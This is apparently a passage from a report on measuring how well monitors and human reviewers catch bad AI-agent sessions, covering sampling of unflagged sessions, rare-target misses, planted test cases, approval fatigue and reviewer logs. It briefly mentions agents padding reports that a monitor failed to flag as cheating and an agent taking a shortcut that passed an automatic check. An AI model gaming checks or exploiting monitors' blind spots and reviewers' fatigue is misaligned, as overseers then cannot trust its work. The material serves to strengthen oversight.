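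Announcing an update without details may not be enough either. In a second study, Mohanty and colleagues told ten regular users of a photo identification site that a new model was available, and let them switch between it and the old one. The users developed contradictory theories about what had changed. One thought the old model was slower, although both took the same time.

Reviewers may also be slow to readjust their trust after a period of errors. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023), participants bet on an AI system's answers, and a few confident mistakes made them worse at judging when it was right. They began to recover about 25 examples later, but still bet less than they should have. By contrast, *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites a study by Zhang and colleagues in which users often kept trusting a system after an update had reduced its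 performance.

### Estimating the misses nobody sees

Precision is fairly easy to keep up to date because reviewers read the alerts anyway. The detection rate also depends on the misses, which reviewers don't see. The company's 45 correct alerts could be 45 of 50 bad sessions or 45 of 450, and the review queue would look the same.

The obvious remedy is to read a random sample of unflagged sessions. If the monitor has missed 5 of them, the chance that a sample of 1,000 contains none is

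(1 − 1,000 / 9,756)⁵ ≈ 58%

The most likely result is "no bad sessions found", which is still consistent with up to about 29 misses and a detection rate as low as 61%. Reading the sample takes 167 hours, four times as long as reading all the alerts. To show that the detection rate is at least 80%, reviewers would have to read about 2,700 unflagged sessions without finding a bad one. If there are actually 5 misses, the chance of finding none of them is only about 20%.

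Srikumar and Nguyen suggest that companies learn from network security, where monitoring tools may log one packet in every 1,000. That rate can work for measuring common traffic but not for finding rare misbehaviour. If the company sampled one unflagged session in 1,000, it would find one of its misses about every 16 years. Srikumar and Nguyen also recommend heavier monitoring where the stakes are higher, which makes more sense here.

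Sampling by score is a cheaper way to find misses, because a bad session that escapes an alert often scores only a little below the threshold. Suppose again that scores follow two normal curves, and reviewers read the 500 highest-scoring unflagged sessions plus a random 500 of the others:

| Unflagged sessions | Total | Misses among them | Sessions read | Misses found on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
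| Highest scores | 500 | 3.4 | 500 | 3.4 |
| All others | 9,256 | 1.6 | 500 | 0.1 |

This method finds 3 or 4 misses on average, while a purely random sample of 1,000 finds one every two months. Reviewers can't treat the result as a random sample, so to estimate the total they multiply the misses found in each group by the number of sessions in that group and divide by the number read. Each miss found among the other sessions therefore counts as about 18.5 misses.

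This method is much better at finding misses than at showing that few remain. If the reviewers find 3 misses in the top group and none in the second, the estimate is 3, but the second group could still contain about 56. The detection rate could then be as low as 43%, a weaker guarantee than the random sample gives. The two curves are also assumed. Kezendirane's Gemini monitor didn't recognise padded reports as cheating at all, and sessions like those may score far below the threshold. A company should start with the highest scores to learn what its monitor overlooks, but it needs a large random sample or planted cases to state a detection rate.

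### What rarity does to reviewers

These calculations assume that whoever reads a bad session recognises it, but people who search for rare things often miss them. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in pictures cluttered with other objects. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

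People's tendency to miss rare targets may partly come from pressing the wrong key. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found that the effect largely disappeared in a simpler search when people could correct their last answer. Wolfe's group later showed that it can persist despite corrections when the search is harder.

Professionals also miss more targets when targets are rare. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. The radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. When six radiologists read the same 100 cases in a session where half showed cancer, they missed 12%. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013) found the same pattern among 125 newly trained airport security officers, who detected more threats in simulated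 bags when threats were common. The officers also did better on a block with rare threats if they had just completed a block with many threats and immediate feedback.

Reading a transcript is a different task from searching an image, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over. If they do, the alert queue, where 18% of sessions are bad, is less of a worry than the unflagged sessions, where only one in 1,950 is. That is far rarer than any target Wolfe's volunteers searched for. If the people who check a random 1,000 unflagged sessions overlook 30% of the bad ones, finding none is compatible with the monitor having missed about 42 bad sessions instead of 29, and its detection rate could be as low as 52%.

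### Planted cases

Airports test their screeners with threat image projection. Software inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag, then shows the screener whether they caught it. This measures screeners' performance and gives them feedback that the job otherwise rarely provides.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) similarly proposes planting known errors in AI agents' output to test the people who oversee them. It would treat a missed error as direct evidence of degraded judgement, which could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. But a single miss is weak evidence, because a reviewer who catches 80% of bad sessions when alert still has a 67% chance of missing at least one of five planted ones.

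Even 20 planted cases give only a rough estimate of reviewers' catch rate. If they catch 16, the 95% interval is 58% to 92%. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), who studied when projected threat images can measure an individual screener's performance, recommended combining results from many images and using a large, representative library of threats. Like any test set, a library of planted sessions contains only the kinds of misbehaviour that someone thought of. Reviewers may also learn to recognise the planted sessions, for example by an unfamiliar project name.

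What a test case measures depends on where the company inserts it. A bad session inserted among the agent's real sessions tests the monitor and reviewer together. A flagged session inserted in the review queue tests only the reviewer, and a session inserted among the unflagged ones tests the people who audit unflagged sessions.

The main objection to planted cases is that they change the base rate reviewers learn. Adding 20 bad sessions to the month's 244 alerts raises the share of correct alerts from 18% to 25%. The higher share can make reviewers confirm alerts more readily, as in a test before launch, and it makes the stated track record wrong. The change is far larger in an audit of unflagged sessions, where 10 planted cases in 1,000 make bad sessions about 20 times as common.

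The company can keep the alert queue at its natural mix by adding about 88 known false alerts along with the 20 correct ones. Reading all 108 takes 18 hours, so the company may prefer to spread them over several months. For audits, some distortion of the mix may be worth accepting, since the airport experiment suggests that a period with more targets helps people find rare ones. But the catch rate measured this way applies only while the company keeps planting cases.

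Reviewers should know that some cases are planted, and they should learn whether a case was planted as soon as they decide on it. Otherwise they may waste time questioning a programmer about a session that never happened.

### Approval fatigue

Some reviewers approve an agent's actions one at a time instead of judging alerts. Approval fatigue is the tendency to stop examining approval requests after many harmless ones. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Anthropic and Perplexity identify it as a core vulnerability.

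*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that sending more actions to a person can make a system less safe. Someone who would read each of five requests carefully may approve a malicious action without looking by the three-hundredth. Lowering the threshold of the company's monitor to catch 95% of bad sessions instead of 90% would about double the alerts, from 244 to 495. If reviewers recognise 80% of the bad sessions they see, they now catch 36 a month and would catch 38 with the lower threshold, provided the extra alerts didn't tire them. If fatigue reduced their recognition rate to below 76%, they would catch fewer than they do now.

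Mitchell and colleagues go further and argue that overseeing agents erodes the skills that oversight requires. Their position paper draws on research in other settings, self-reports by developers and early studies of AI use, but includes no new measurements of reviewers. Its suggestions, such as breaks, rotating reviewers between tasks and regular practice without AI help, are easy enough to try before the larger claim is settled.

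### What reviewer logs can show

The approval rate is the easiest figure to extract from the logs of reviewers' decisions that the company already has, but it is one of the hardest to interpret as evidence of fatigue. Suppose an agent asks permission for 1,000 actions, 5 of them harmful. A reviewer who refuses exactly those 5 approves 99.5% of requests, and so does one who refuses 5 at random. *Who Should I Trust* (2023), which measured trust by agreement with an AI system, acknowledges a related problem. When a person's answer matches the system's, agreement can't show whether they followed the system or reached the same answer themselves.

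The Singapore Consensus reports Anthropic measurements which suggest that experienced users let agents act without approval more often but also interrupt them more often. These users would look careless in a log that recorded only approvals.

Time per alert is slightly more informative. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or that take no longer when the agent's work gets more complex. Both could indicate fatigue, but reviews also get shorter as people gain skill or after a better display shows them where to look. Very short times are easier to interpret. Passi and Singh cite a run in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to answer one simple geography question. Reading that takes about half an hour at an ordinary speed, so a reviewer who closes the case in two minutes hasn't read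 it all, though they may have read the part that matters.

Mitchell and colleagues also propose recording whether reviewers ask for more information when the stakes rise, but they don't report testing this.

To learn whether decisions were right, someone has to read some of the sessions again. A second reader could take 50 dismissed alerts a month, which is about 8 hours of work, without seeing the first reviewer's reasons:

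| Reviewer | Alerts dismissed | Bad sessions among them | Expected in 50 second readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirms 80% of correct alerts and 10% of false ones | 188 | 9 | 2 |
| Dismisses the same number at random | 188 | 35 | 9 |
| Dismisses everything | 244 | 45 | 9 |

The first two reviewers dismiss alerts at the same rate, but the second readings will usually show the difference between them. The company should also have someone reread some confirmed alerts, or it will reward reviewers who confirm too many.

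The second reader has to examine how the agent worked as well as its result. In the laboratory that Passi and Singh observed, one task was to compare how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and off. The agent's answer fell within the accepted range, so an automatic check passed it. The researchers looked at its steps and found that it had used one fly to represent the whole group, and that fly's speed happened to be close to the average. A second reader who checked only the answer would have recorded the automatic check's approval as correct.

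This case, observed in fieldwork, shows that such errors occur but not how often. Passi and Singh also argue that organisations should give overseers enough time, training and authority to stop an agent. Their fieldwork makes this recommendation plausible but does not test it. Reviewers' authority affects how a company should interpret its logs, because a reviewer who isn't allowed to block a session will have a low blocking rate however carefully they read.

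Mitchell and colleagues warn that all such records are a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may start to work towards the measure. A reviewer judged on time per alert can leave the transcript open. The numbers are also too small to rank people fairly. If five reviewers share the second readings, 50 in all, even a careful reviewer will have an average of half a bad session among their ten, so a single mistake could be bad luck. The same readings, pooled across reviewers, can still show whether a new threshold or a longer queue has led the team to dismiss more bad sessions.
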